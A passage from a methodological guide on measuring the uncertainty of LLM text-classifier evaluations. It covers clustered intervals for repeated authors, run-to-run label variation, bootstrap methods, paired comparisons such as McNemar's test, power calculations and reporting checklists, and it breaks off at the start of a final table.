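Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.90 and varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a ρ of about 0.11. Anglin then drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The design effect of about 4.2 predicts this result. It means the true standard error is about twice the one the interval uses, so an interval meant to extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction extends less than one.

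Replacing n with the effective sample size in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula corrects most of the error. With 20 people and 30 texts each, it raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval to 93.0%. The remaining gap arises because 20 people give only a rough idea of how much people differ. Anglin's *degrees-of-freedom adjustment* allows for this by reducing the effective sample size further:

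adjusted effective sample size = effective sample size × (1.96/t)²

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of authors minus one. For 20 authors, t is 2.09 and the reduction is 12%. For 5 authors, t is 2.78 and the reduction is 50%. With this adjustment, coverage with 20 people was 94.7%.

In the running example, the adjustment reduces the effective sample size from 105 to 92. The Wilson interval for accuracy then runs from 0.859 to 0.967, instead of 0.886 to 0.958 if the texts were treated as independent.

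The best bootstrap depends on how many texts each person wrote. Anglin tested versions that add a made-up person with one text of each kind, which extends the pseudo-count idea to authors. With about 3 texts per person, the cluster version's intervals came close to 95% coverage, while the hierarchical version's intervals were wider than necessary. With 30 texts per person and 20 people, the cluster version's intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical version.

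The double counting probably explains this pattern. It widens the interval by about 22% with 3 texts per person and by about 11% with 30. The cluster bootstrap has no equivalent of the t adjustment, so with 20 people its interval is roughly 10% too narrow. The hierarchical bootstrap's extra 11% with 30 texts per person happens to compensate for that, but the extra 22% with 3 texts makes the interval too wide.

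For accuracy, precision and recall, the Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval with both adjustments is therefore a good choice whether authors have few texts or many. For F1, researchers should use the pseudo-count cluster bootstrap when authors have about three texts each, and the pseudo-count hierarchical bootstrap when authors have about 30 each. The running example has ten texts per author, which Anglin didn't test, so the hierarchical version is the more cautious choice there.

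Some test sets need no adjustment even though authors appear more than once. If a researcher draws texts at random from the whole collection, and the classifier will sort only that collection, each draw is independent of the others regardless of who wrote the text. Anglin drew random samples of 1,200 texts directly from simulated populations, and ordinary confidence intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time. The adjustment is necessary when the researcher picked authors first and then took their texts, or when the classifier will be used on new authors. Use on new authors also calls for splitting the labelled texts by author.

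### Why the same prompt can give different labels

Most systems pick each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than always giving the most probable one. A setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick less likely words. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. At temperature 1, it answers "negative" in 30% of runs. At temperature 0.5 this drops to 16%, and at 0 the model should always answer "positive".

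In practice, even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. The resulting shifts in probability are tiny, so at temperature 0 they change a label only when two labels are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that above temperature 0, the shifts matter for words with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

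A prompt that asks for reasoning before the label is likely to be less repeatable, because longer answers have more places to diverge. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini's output differed about a quarter of the time at temperature 0. That figure is for free text, where a single changed word counts as a difference, so labels should change less often.

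A provider can also change the model or its software without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 *endpoints*, the addresses through which providers offer particular models, and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities of the first word. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of the two said it makes changes regularly.

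Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year, so a three-month project has roughly a one in five chance of encountering a change. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect changes that might not affect any labels. To check whether the labels are affected, a researcher can classify the test texts again at the end of the project and compare the new labels with the originals. If many more labels differ than between two runs on the same day, the test score no longer describes the classifier.

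### How often labels change

Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles five times each at temperature 0. Most models gave the same label all five times on 88% to 98% of the articles. The lowest figure was 76%, for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o reached 92% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96%. Larger models were not generally more consistent than smaller ones from the same company.

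*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on 3,000 tweets. Each model labelled every tweet for offensive language and hate speech three times at temperature 1. The median kappa between runs was 0.91. Six models were fairly consistent, but Llama 3.1 8B had kappas as low as 0.19.

A model's labels are less repeatable on some tasks than on others. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, ran GPT-3.5 30 times on each of twelve tasks, with up to 500 texts per task. Most labels were highly repeatable. They were least repeatable when the task was to predict a person's vote from a short profile that left out their party and ideology, which gave little basis for an answer.

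High agreement between runs doesn't mean that the labels are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### What more runs can reduce

The variance of an accuracy score has two parts. With n texts and k runs on each,

variance of the score = between-text variance/n + within-text variance/(nk).

The between-text part arises because some texts are harder than others, and another sample would contain a different mix. The within-text part comes from variation in the model's answers to the same text. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. More runs reduce only prediction noise, while more texts reduce both.

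With two categories, two runs are enough to estimate the within-text variance. The estimate is half the share of texts whose label changes between the runs. Suppose the label changes on 6 of the 200 texts in the running example, or 3%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.91. The within-text variance is then 0.015. The total variance is 0.065, so the between-text variance is 0.050.

| Texts | Runs per text | Standard error of accuracy |
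|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.0180 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.0166 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0163 |
| 200 | Unlimited | 0.0158 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.0128 |

Five runs reduce the standard error by about a tenth, and unlimited runs would reduce it by an eighth. Labelling 200 more texts reduces it by 29% but costs far more than running the model again. A researcher whose classifier is this consistent has little reason to make more than one or two runs.

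Repeated runs help more when a model's answers vary a lot. In comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

Two easy mistakes make the standard error much too small. One is to run the classifier five times and calculate the standard error from the spread of the five scores. In the running example, this would give about 0.004 instead of 0.016, because all five runs use the same 200 texts. Wang notes that some published benchmarks measure uncertainty this way. The other mistake is to treat the five runs as 1,000 independent answers, which would give 0.008. Miller warns against this because five answers to one text are related in the same way as five texts by one author.

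Miller advises against changing the temperature to remove the noise. If a model is right 60% of the time on one text and 40% on another, at temperature 0 it will usually be right every time on the first and wrong every time on the second. This replaces variation between runs with variation between texts, which more runs can't reduce, and it may also change the average accuracy. Researchers should test the classifier at the temperature they will use for the full collection.

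If the label is the first word of the answer, Miller suggests scoring each text by the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This gives the same result as averaging over unlimited runs. However, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities.

### How to resample several runs

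In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of five ways to bootstrap accuracy when a model may answer each text several times. The simulated classifier chose among four categories and had a true accuracy of 0.70 in a single run. The table gives the results for 200 texts, with five runs per text for every method except the first. Indeed simulated 2,000 test sets and resampled each one 5,000 times.

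| Method | What each resample contains | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Randomly drawn texts, with the only label each has | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Single draw | Randomly drawn texts, with one of each text's five labels | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster | Randomly drawn texts, with all five labels | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical | Randomly drawn texts, with five labels drawn again from each text's five | 98.9% | 0.078 |
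| Majority vote | Randomly drawn texts, with each text's most common label | 0.0% | 0.089 |

The cluster bootstrap was the best method for several runs, with accurate coverage and the narrowest interval. The single-draw interval is too wide because it describes the uncertainty of one run, while the score is an average over five. The hierarchical bootstrap double-counts noise, as it does with authors. It has no advantage here to make up for this, because each text is its own cluster and 200 clusters are enough.

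An interval from a single run also had the right coverage. Resampling never changes a saved answer, but the saved answers already include errors on texts whose labels vary between runs, so the interval allows for run-to-run noise. This works if the labels vary independently from one text to the next. The interval doesn't account for a model update, which may change many labels in the same direction.

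Indeed's simulation makes repeated runs look more useful than they usually are for classification. The program drew every label at random from probabilities that depended only on the text's true category, so nearly all texts were unstable. The intra-class correlation between runs on the same text, ρ, was only about 0.025. Going from one run to k runs multiplies the width of the interval by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). For five runs, this factor is 0.47 with Indeed's ρ, but 0.90 in the running example, where labels change on 3% of texts and ρ is 0.77.

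Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025), in *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, propose another method. They put the labels from all runs into one pool and draw as many single labels as there are texts. With 200 texts and three runs, each resample contains 200 of the 600 labels. They want a range that will contain the scores of future runs, and in their experiments three runs were enough to produce one. As an interval for the average over runs, this range has the same defect as the single-draw method, because it doesn't narrow as runs are added.

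If the texts also share authors, the program should resample authors, keeping all of each author's texts and every run on those texts together. Resampling individual texts would bring back the error that Anglin measured.

### One run, an average or a majority vote

Researchers can score repeated answers in three ways, and the right one depends on how they will use the classifier.

Many researchers classify a collection once, save the labels and analyse them. If the test texts were part of that run, the score on them estimates the accuracy of the saved labels. An average over several runs estimates the accuracy to expect if someone ran the prompt again. The two accuracies are nearly the same for a large collection. With 10,000 texts and labels as stable as in the running example, the accuracy of one complete run would typically differ from the long-run average by only about 0.1 percentage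 points.

A majority vote over several runs is a different classifier from a single run. If a model has a 0.70 probability of classifying each text correctly, independently in each run, a vote of three runs is correct with probability 0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30, or about 0.78. The majority-vote intervals in Indeed's simulation almost never contained 0.70 because they measured the accuracy of the vote, which was higher. Researchers should report a vote's score only if they will also use a vote to classify the full collection.

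Voting helps less when most labels are stable. Suppose 10 of the 200 texts are unstable and the model is right on each of them 70% of the time. A vote of three would raise accuracy by about 0.4 points and take three times as many model calls. On texts where the model is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. If the model is right 40% of the time on a text, a vote of three is right 35% of the time.

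### Different wordings of the same prompt

Labels also change when a researcher rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. A confidence interval for a frozen prompt doesn't include this variation, and it shouldn't, because the researcher will use only that prompt. But readers may want to know whether a result depends on the wording, so researchers should report prompt stability separately.

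Barrie and colleagues use a *Prompt Stability Score* to measure how consistently a model labels texts when the prompt is reworded. A separate program paraphrases the prompt but keeps the required answer format. The model then labels the same texts with each version, and Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement between versions. They suggest 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability, as is common for human annotators. In their tests with GPT-3.5, agreement fell below 0.8 or became erratic with fairly close paraphrases on several tasks, including classifying the tone of news articles and opinions about political figures. More distant paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning of the prompt, so low agreement among those is less informative.

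*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the pairwise agreement rate, which is based on how often two prompts give the same label. It found that a majority vote across prompts made labels only partly stable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses another simpler measure, the disagreement among its 64 prompts on each text. If a share q of the prompts give a text a positive label, the disagreement is 2q(1 − q), which is 0 when all prompts give the same label and 0.5 when they split evenly. The texts with the highest values are good places to look for gaps in the category definitions.

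These measures compare the model's labels with each other, so a researcher can calculate them on unlabelled texts without using the test set. A small sample can also be enough, as Barrie and colleagues recovered the main patterns for most datasets with only 2% of the texts.

Other details of the request can matter as much as the wording. Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions constant but varied whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa between these designs was 0.76, compared with 0.91 between repeated runs. Across all models and designs, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

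They then calculated a 95% margin of error for the share of tweets in each category, adding one source of variation at a time.

| Variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also the design of the request | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Also the choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

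These margins don't apply to every task, because hate speech and offensive language are unusually subjective categories and some of the models compared, such as Llama 3.1 8B, are weak. The margins also concern the share of tweets in a category rather than accuracy or F1. Anyone who wants to estimate how common something is should try several reasonable designs and publish the range of results, since repeating a single design would have revealed almost none of this variation.

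A researcher who reports a range of F1 scores over paraphrases should keep the frozen prompt's score as the main result. Switching to the paraphrase with the highest test score would bring back the winner's curse. If stability is low, Barrie and colleagues suggest first checking whether the model is returning labels in the wrong format. This was the main problem when they classified survey answers about the most important political issue, and agreement rose sharply once they removed the malformed outputs. On the short voter profiles, this hardly helped because the texts didn't contain enough information.

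## Comparing two prompts or models on the same texts

Suppose the prompt from the running example, A, makes 14 errors on the 200 test texts, and a new prompt, B, makes 6. Their accuracies are 0.93 and 0.97. Before switching to B, a researcher needs to know whether it would also do better on the rest of the collection. The calculations below assume that the researcher wrote and chose both prompts using development texts, since using the test texts to choose prompts would inflate the winner's score.

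### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The Wilson interval for accuracy is 0.886 to 0.958 for A and 0.936 to 0.986 for B. These intervals overlap, so many readers would conclude that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, including when the scores come from separate samples. If both scores have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of a single score, so the difference is significant once it reaches 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. Between 2.77 and 3.92, the difference is significant although the intervals overlap.

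*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though the *p-value* for the difference is 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true values were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

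Greenland and colleagues add that if one estimate's confidence interval contains the other estimate, the difference is not significant. This holds for separate samples but can fail when two classifiers label the same texts. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) had several models choose the right kind of doctor based on 546 patients' descriptions of their problems. Gemini was right on 90.3% and Grok on 88.3%. Each model's interval contains the other's score, but a test comparing the two models text by text gives a p-value of 0.035, before any correction for the study's other comparisons.

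### An interval for the difference

The next table shows how A's and B's errors overlap.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 185 | 1 | 186 |
| A wrong | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 194 | 6 | 200 |

Only 10 texts distinguish the two prompts. Give each text a value of +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (9 − 1)/200, or 0.04, which is the difference in accuracy. Its standard error is

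paired standard error = √((d − difference²)/n) = √((0.05 − 0.0016)/200) = 0.016.

Here d is the share of texts on which exactly one prompt is right. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.070, which is evidence that B is more accurate.

Both prompts were tested on the same easy and hard texts, so most of the sampling error affected their scores equally. Ignoring this and treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give a standard error for the difference of √(0.018² + 0.012²), or 0.022, and an interval of −0.003 to 0.083, which includes zero.

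Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only summary figures:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the two classifiers' results on individual texts, which is 0.53 here. If a paper reports neither r nor the classifiers' answers for individual texts, readers can only calculate the wider, unpaired interval.

If some texts share an author, the researcher should calculate Miller's clustered standard error from the differences between the two classifiers' scores on each text (+1, 0 or −1), not from one classifier's scores.

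Running each prompt several times also reduces the standard error more in a comparison than for a single score. Wang compared all pairs of models on many tests and found that variation in the models' answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. Suppose each prompt's label changes on 3% of the texts between runs. This variation accounts for 0.030 of the 0.048 inside the formula above, and averaging five runs of each prompt would reduce the standard error from 0.016 to 0.011. For A's accuracy alone, five runs reduced the standard error by about a tenth.

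### McNemar's test

*McNemar's test* gives a p-value for a difference in accuracy. If the two prompts were equally accurate, then on each of the 10 texts where only one is right, it would be equally likely to be A or B, like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and 22 of them split 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 in either direction. The exact p-value is therefore 22/1,024, or 0.021.

The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split. Of the 22 sequences, 20 split exactly 9 to 1, so the mid-p value is (2 + 10)/1,024, or 0.012.

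Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test would wrongly find a difference between two equal probabilities. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% significance threshold, the exact version did so 2.0% of the time on average, which is much more cautious than necessary, and the mid-p version did so 3.5% of the time. The mid-p version stayed below 5% in every scenario, so they recommend it and advise against reporting the exact one. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for comparing two classifiers.

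The choice between the exact and mid-p tests matters most when the classifiers rarely disagree. If five texts favour B and none favour A, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared human listeners with models that judge recordings, using at most eight clips per condition. The exact test rejected several comparisons in which every disagreement favoured the same side. With so few clips, the test needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction, to reach significance.

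McNemar's test also works for recall if the researcher uses only the positive texts. It doesn't work for precision, because A and B label different texts as positive, so their precision scores have different denominators. F1 has the same problem, so the researcher needs to use the bootstrap for it.

### The paired bootstrap for F1

Suppose B finds 37 of the 40 positives and raises 3 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.925, compared with A's 0.829. The *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of this difference:

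1. Make a table with one row per test text, containing the reference label, A's label and B's label.
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement.
3. Calculate both F1 scores on these same rows.
4. Subtract A's F1 from B's and save the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times, and calculate the standard error and interval from the saved differences as usual.

If A alone misses 4 positives and raises 5 false alarms, and B alone misses 1 positive, the difference of 0.096 has a standard error of about 0.039 and an interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.18. Drawing separate resamples for A and B would raise the standard error to about 0.055, and the interval would then include zero. If some texts share an author, the program should draw authors rather than texts in step 2.

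The two prompts disagree on only five positives, of which B classifies four correctly and A one. The mid-p value for recall is 0.22, so the gain in F1 doesn't show that B improves recall.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) used this method to compare a new way of prompting a classifier with the second-best method on each of six tasks. The new method had a higher macro F1 on all six, but the interval for the difference excluded zero on only three. On one of the other three, the gain was 0.3 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 1.2.

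A paired test is fair only if both classifiers have been tuned to the task in the same way. *Baszta* (2026) compares two Polish safety classifiers after setting the thresholds of both on the same 187 texts, then tests them on 333 others. The new classifier was significantly better only on micro F1. Even that lead should be read against a simple baseline, because a program that always answers "crime" would reach a micro F1 of 0.910 on this test set.

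#### Why the share of wins is not a p-value

In the running example, B has the higher accuracy in about 99.6% of resamples. The resamples come from data in which B is already 0.04 ahead, so they show how much that lead varies. A p-value requires the distribution of differences when the true difference is zero, so the remaining 0.4% is not a p-value, although researchers sometimes report it as one. They also sometimes misread the 99.6% as the probability that B is really better.

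Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, proposed a correction, which *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes. The researcher subtracts the observed difference from every resampled difference, which centres the distribution on zero, and then counts the resamples where the result is still larger than the observed difference. These are the resamples whose uncentred difference was more than twice the observed one. In the example, about 0.6% of resamples have a lead of more than 0.08, and another 0.6% have a lead of exactly 0.08. Doubling the share to allow for differences in either direction gives a p-value of 0.011 without these ties and 0.024 with them, close to McNemar's 0.012 and 0.021.

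A common shortcut is to double the share of resamples in which the order reverses, as *Quality over Quantity* (2026) does. This gives nearly the same p-value as centring if the resampled differences are spread symmetrically around the observed one, but it can fail badly when there are few disagreements. If only B is right on five texts and there are none on which only A is right, A never scores higher than B in any resample. The shortcut then gives a p-value of zero, while the exact McNemar value is 0.063.

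### Intervals for small test sets

The paired bootstrap and the normal interval for a difference are too narrow on small samples, as they are for single scores. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated pairs of models that answered the same questions, usually with positively correlated results. On the smaller test sets, every non-Bayesian interval they tested contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation. However, they drew the two accuracies independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so the models differed by 33 points on average, much more than two prompts for the same task usually do.

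Arawjo's simulations also covered differences in accuracy. The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals.

| Interval and data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, synthetic | 0.629 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.886 |
| Smooth bootstrap, synthetic | 0.684 | 0.811 | 0.869 | 0.915 |
| Paired Bayesian, synthetic | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| Bonett–Price, synthetic | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
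| Percentile bootstrap, real | 0.830 | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| Bonett–Price, real | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.968 |

On the synthetic data, no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the resampled values, performed best. Arawjo doesn't say that this shortfall is limited to the synthetic data, but on the real data the ordinary percentile bootstrap did reach 95% with 100 items.

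Many of the synthetic cases are extreme, such as one where the first model never passes an item and the second passes 52%. Others are realistic for good classifiers. In one, both models are right on 90% of items and only the second is right on another 8%. With 15 items, 29% of samples from this case contain no disagreement between the models. In those samples, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true difference of 0.08.

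The *Bonett–Price interval*, published in 2012, avoids this by adding one text to each of the two disagreement counts. With b texts on which only B is right and c on which only A is right,

p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2)).

In the running example, p₁ is 10/202 and p₂ is 2/202, so the interval is 0.006 to 0.073. The method's lowest coverage in any of Arawjo's cases was 0.917, compared with 0.890 for the paired Bayesian interval. Its intervals are somewhat wider than necessary on average, which is acceptable for a method that needs only three numbers. Neither simulation tested differences in F1, so it is safer to assume that a paired bootstrap interval for F1 is probably too narrow when the classifiers differ on few positives.

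### Several comparisons at once

If a researcher compares four new prompts with the current one, and none is really better or worse, the chance of at least one significant result can reach about 19%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, for which the same calculation gives 30%. These figures assume independent tests, but tests on the same texts are usually correlated, which lowers the chance somewhat.

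*Holm's method* keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match.

| Comparison with A | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
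|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.012 | 4 | 0.048 |
| C | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| E | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 |

Three of the differences were significant before the correction, and only B's is significant after it.

The *Šidák correction* does the same for intervals by raising each one's confidence level. For a 95% chance that all four intervals contain their true differences, assuming independence, each needs a level of 0.95^(1/4), or 98.7%, so 2.49 replaces 1.96. B's wider Bonett–Price interval, −0.003 to 0.082, includes zero, although Holm's p-value is still below 0.05. The two methods can give different results in borderline cases like this one, and the evidence for B is best described as suggestive. Arawjo recommends Šidák for intervals on fewer than 100 items. In the simulations, Šidák's average coverage of all the differences at once never fell below 95%.

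Ali and colleagues applied Holm's method to four comparisons, which raised the p-value for the comparison between Gemini and Grok from 0.035 to 0.104. This correction may still be too lenient, because Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores among five language models, and anyone who picks them for that reason has in effect compared all ten possible pairs.

### How many texts a comparison needs

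The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the approximate number of texts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²,

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and d is again the share of texts on which exactly one classifier is right.

| Share of texts on which only one is right | Texts to detect a 2-point gain | Texts to detect a 5-point gain |
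|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 |

In the 5% row, a 5-point gain means that the new classifier gets every text right that the old one got right, which is rare. With 200 texts, the smallest gain that a researcher can detect with 80% power is about 4.3 points at 5% disagreement and 8.7 points at 20% disagreement. Small rewordings of a prompt often produce smaller gains than that.

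A paired analysis needs fewer texts than an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the required number of questions was typically about twice as large under an unpaired calculation as under a paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance between the two models.

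Kotawala also warns about a mistake in the other direction. Several common calculators give the number of texts per group for two separate samples. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to adapt it to a paired design gives about half the texts required. For accuracies of 0.65 and 0.60 with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 texts instead of 1,028.

Even very large tests can't separate models whose scores are close enough. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between consecutively ranked models were too small to detect with 80% power. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for questions being grouped by subject.

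A comparison with low power often finds no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the classifiers are equally accurate. Suppose two prompts each make 10 errors on 200 texts, and 5 of these errors are on the same texts. Their scores are identical, but the Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from −0.034 to 0.034. A researcher who wants to switch to a cheaper model should therefore decide beforehand how much accuracy they would give up, then check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

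Comparing accuracy takes less labelling than the table suggests. Texts that both classifiers label the same way don't affect the difference in accuracy, whatever the correct label is. The researcher can therefore run both classifiers on 970 random unlabelled texts and have annotators label only those on which the classifiers disagree, which is about 49 texts if they disagree on 5%. Estimating either classifier's own accuracy or F1 still requires a fully labelled random sample.

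## What an evaluation report should contain

A reader who learns only that a classifier "reached 93% accuracy" can't tell whether the researcher drew a random sample, tried fifty prompts or left out the texts that the model refused to label. Social scientists, journalists and government institutes have published guidance on what to report. They largely agree that a report should describe the model and the prompt, but differ most on separate test sets and uncertainty.

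### Published guidance

McLaren and colleagues ask political scientists who label texts with LLMs to report at least seven things:

1. the model's name, version and number of parameters
2. its *quantisation*, the rounding of a model's internal numbers to save memory
3. the full prompt, or a representative template
4. the sampling settings, including temperature
5. whether the prompt contained examples, and if so how many and how the researchers chose them
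6. the hardware
7. the running time and energy use

Another researcher could rerun the classifier from this information but couldn't judge its score, because the list leaves out the number of test texts, the source of the reference labels and any measure of uncertainty. McLaren and colleagues recommend a held-out test set elsewhere in their paper. Their own results come from a single run of each configuration, without confidence intervals, because they preferred to use their computing budget to test many configurations. That is a fair reason to skip repeated runs but not the bootstrap, which reuses the saved answers and takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

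For software engineers, *Enhancing the ECSER pipeline* extends an existing evaluation procedure to LLMs. It reviews studies from 2024 that used LLM classifiers and finds "lacklustre reporting standards" and a pattern of unsupported conclusions. The procedure covers how to design and compare prompts, and how to assess a classifier's fairness, robustness, sustainability and calibration (whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). The paper also uses the procedure to repeat a study in which LLMs predicted the results of Python tests without running them, and fails to confirm some of the original conclusions.

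*Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (August 2026), published by IRE, an American association of investigative reporters, lists five elements for data journalists to include: the dataset, the model, the definition of the category, the number of texts labelled by hand and the accuracy on them. Its example is a newspaper analysis of 65,918 posts from Elon Musk's account. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the posts about race, with 93% accuracy on 400 hand-labelled posts (Wilson interval 90% to 95%). But if only 7% of the posts were about race, a program that always answered "no" would also be right 93% of the time, so readers need the confusion matrix too.

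The IRE article also advises journalists to adjust the prompt until its accuracy on the hand-labelled sample is good enough, but doesn't mention a separate test set. If they publish the accuracy on that same sample, it could be too high. The article suggests that reporters who correct some labels by hand before publication also give the accuracy of the corrected labels, since the story's numbers are based on them. This suggestion is worth adopting and is missing from the other guidance.

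Government institutes have concentrated on tests of general AI capabilities, but much of their advice also applies to classifiers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, introduced a draft guide for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. According to Arawjo, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* gives the most detailed advice on splitting the data: 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds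 that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The percentages suit small projects poorly because they leave few texts for testing. With 300 labelled texts, the test set would contain 60 to 90, and an accuracy of 0.80 would have a margin of ±8 to ±10 points. A test set of 200 would reduce the margin to ±5.5 points.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) recommends confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The post doesn't name the method, but the numbers match the Wilson interval. The post describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, which is a common misreading. The score on a second set would have its own sampling error, so it would fall inside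 the first interval only about five times in six.

Arawjo's checklist is for studies in which an LLM scores a large dataset and people label part of it. The table compares the guidance on the two points where it differs most.

| Guidance | Intended readers | Separate test data | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLaren and colleagues | Political scientists | Yes, for anyone who revises the prompt, but not among the seven items | Not among the seven items |
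| IRE | Data journalists | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Third-party evaluators | Three separate sets | Standard error, confidence interval or credible interval |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Evaluators of all kinds | No development set, but part of the test data should stay unpublished | Confidence interval |
| Arawjo | Researchers who use LLMs to score data | Yes | Corrected interval or p-value, with effective sample size |

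Figures on reporting practice cover individual checklist items, not whole checklists. In the reviews described earlier, 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 7 of 29 papers on literature screening gave the full confusion matrix. The reviewed papers predate the 2026 guidance, so these figures don't measure its effect.

### One list

All five sources in the table ask evaluators to report the model and its prompt or category definition. Only the international network tells them to record which settings they tried and discarded, and none of the five asks for a confusion matrix. The next table combines the sources' advice and adds what they leave out.

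| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
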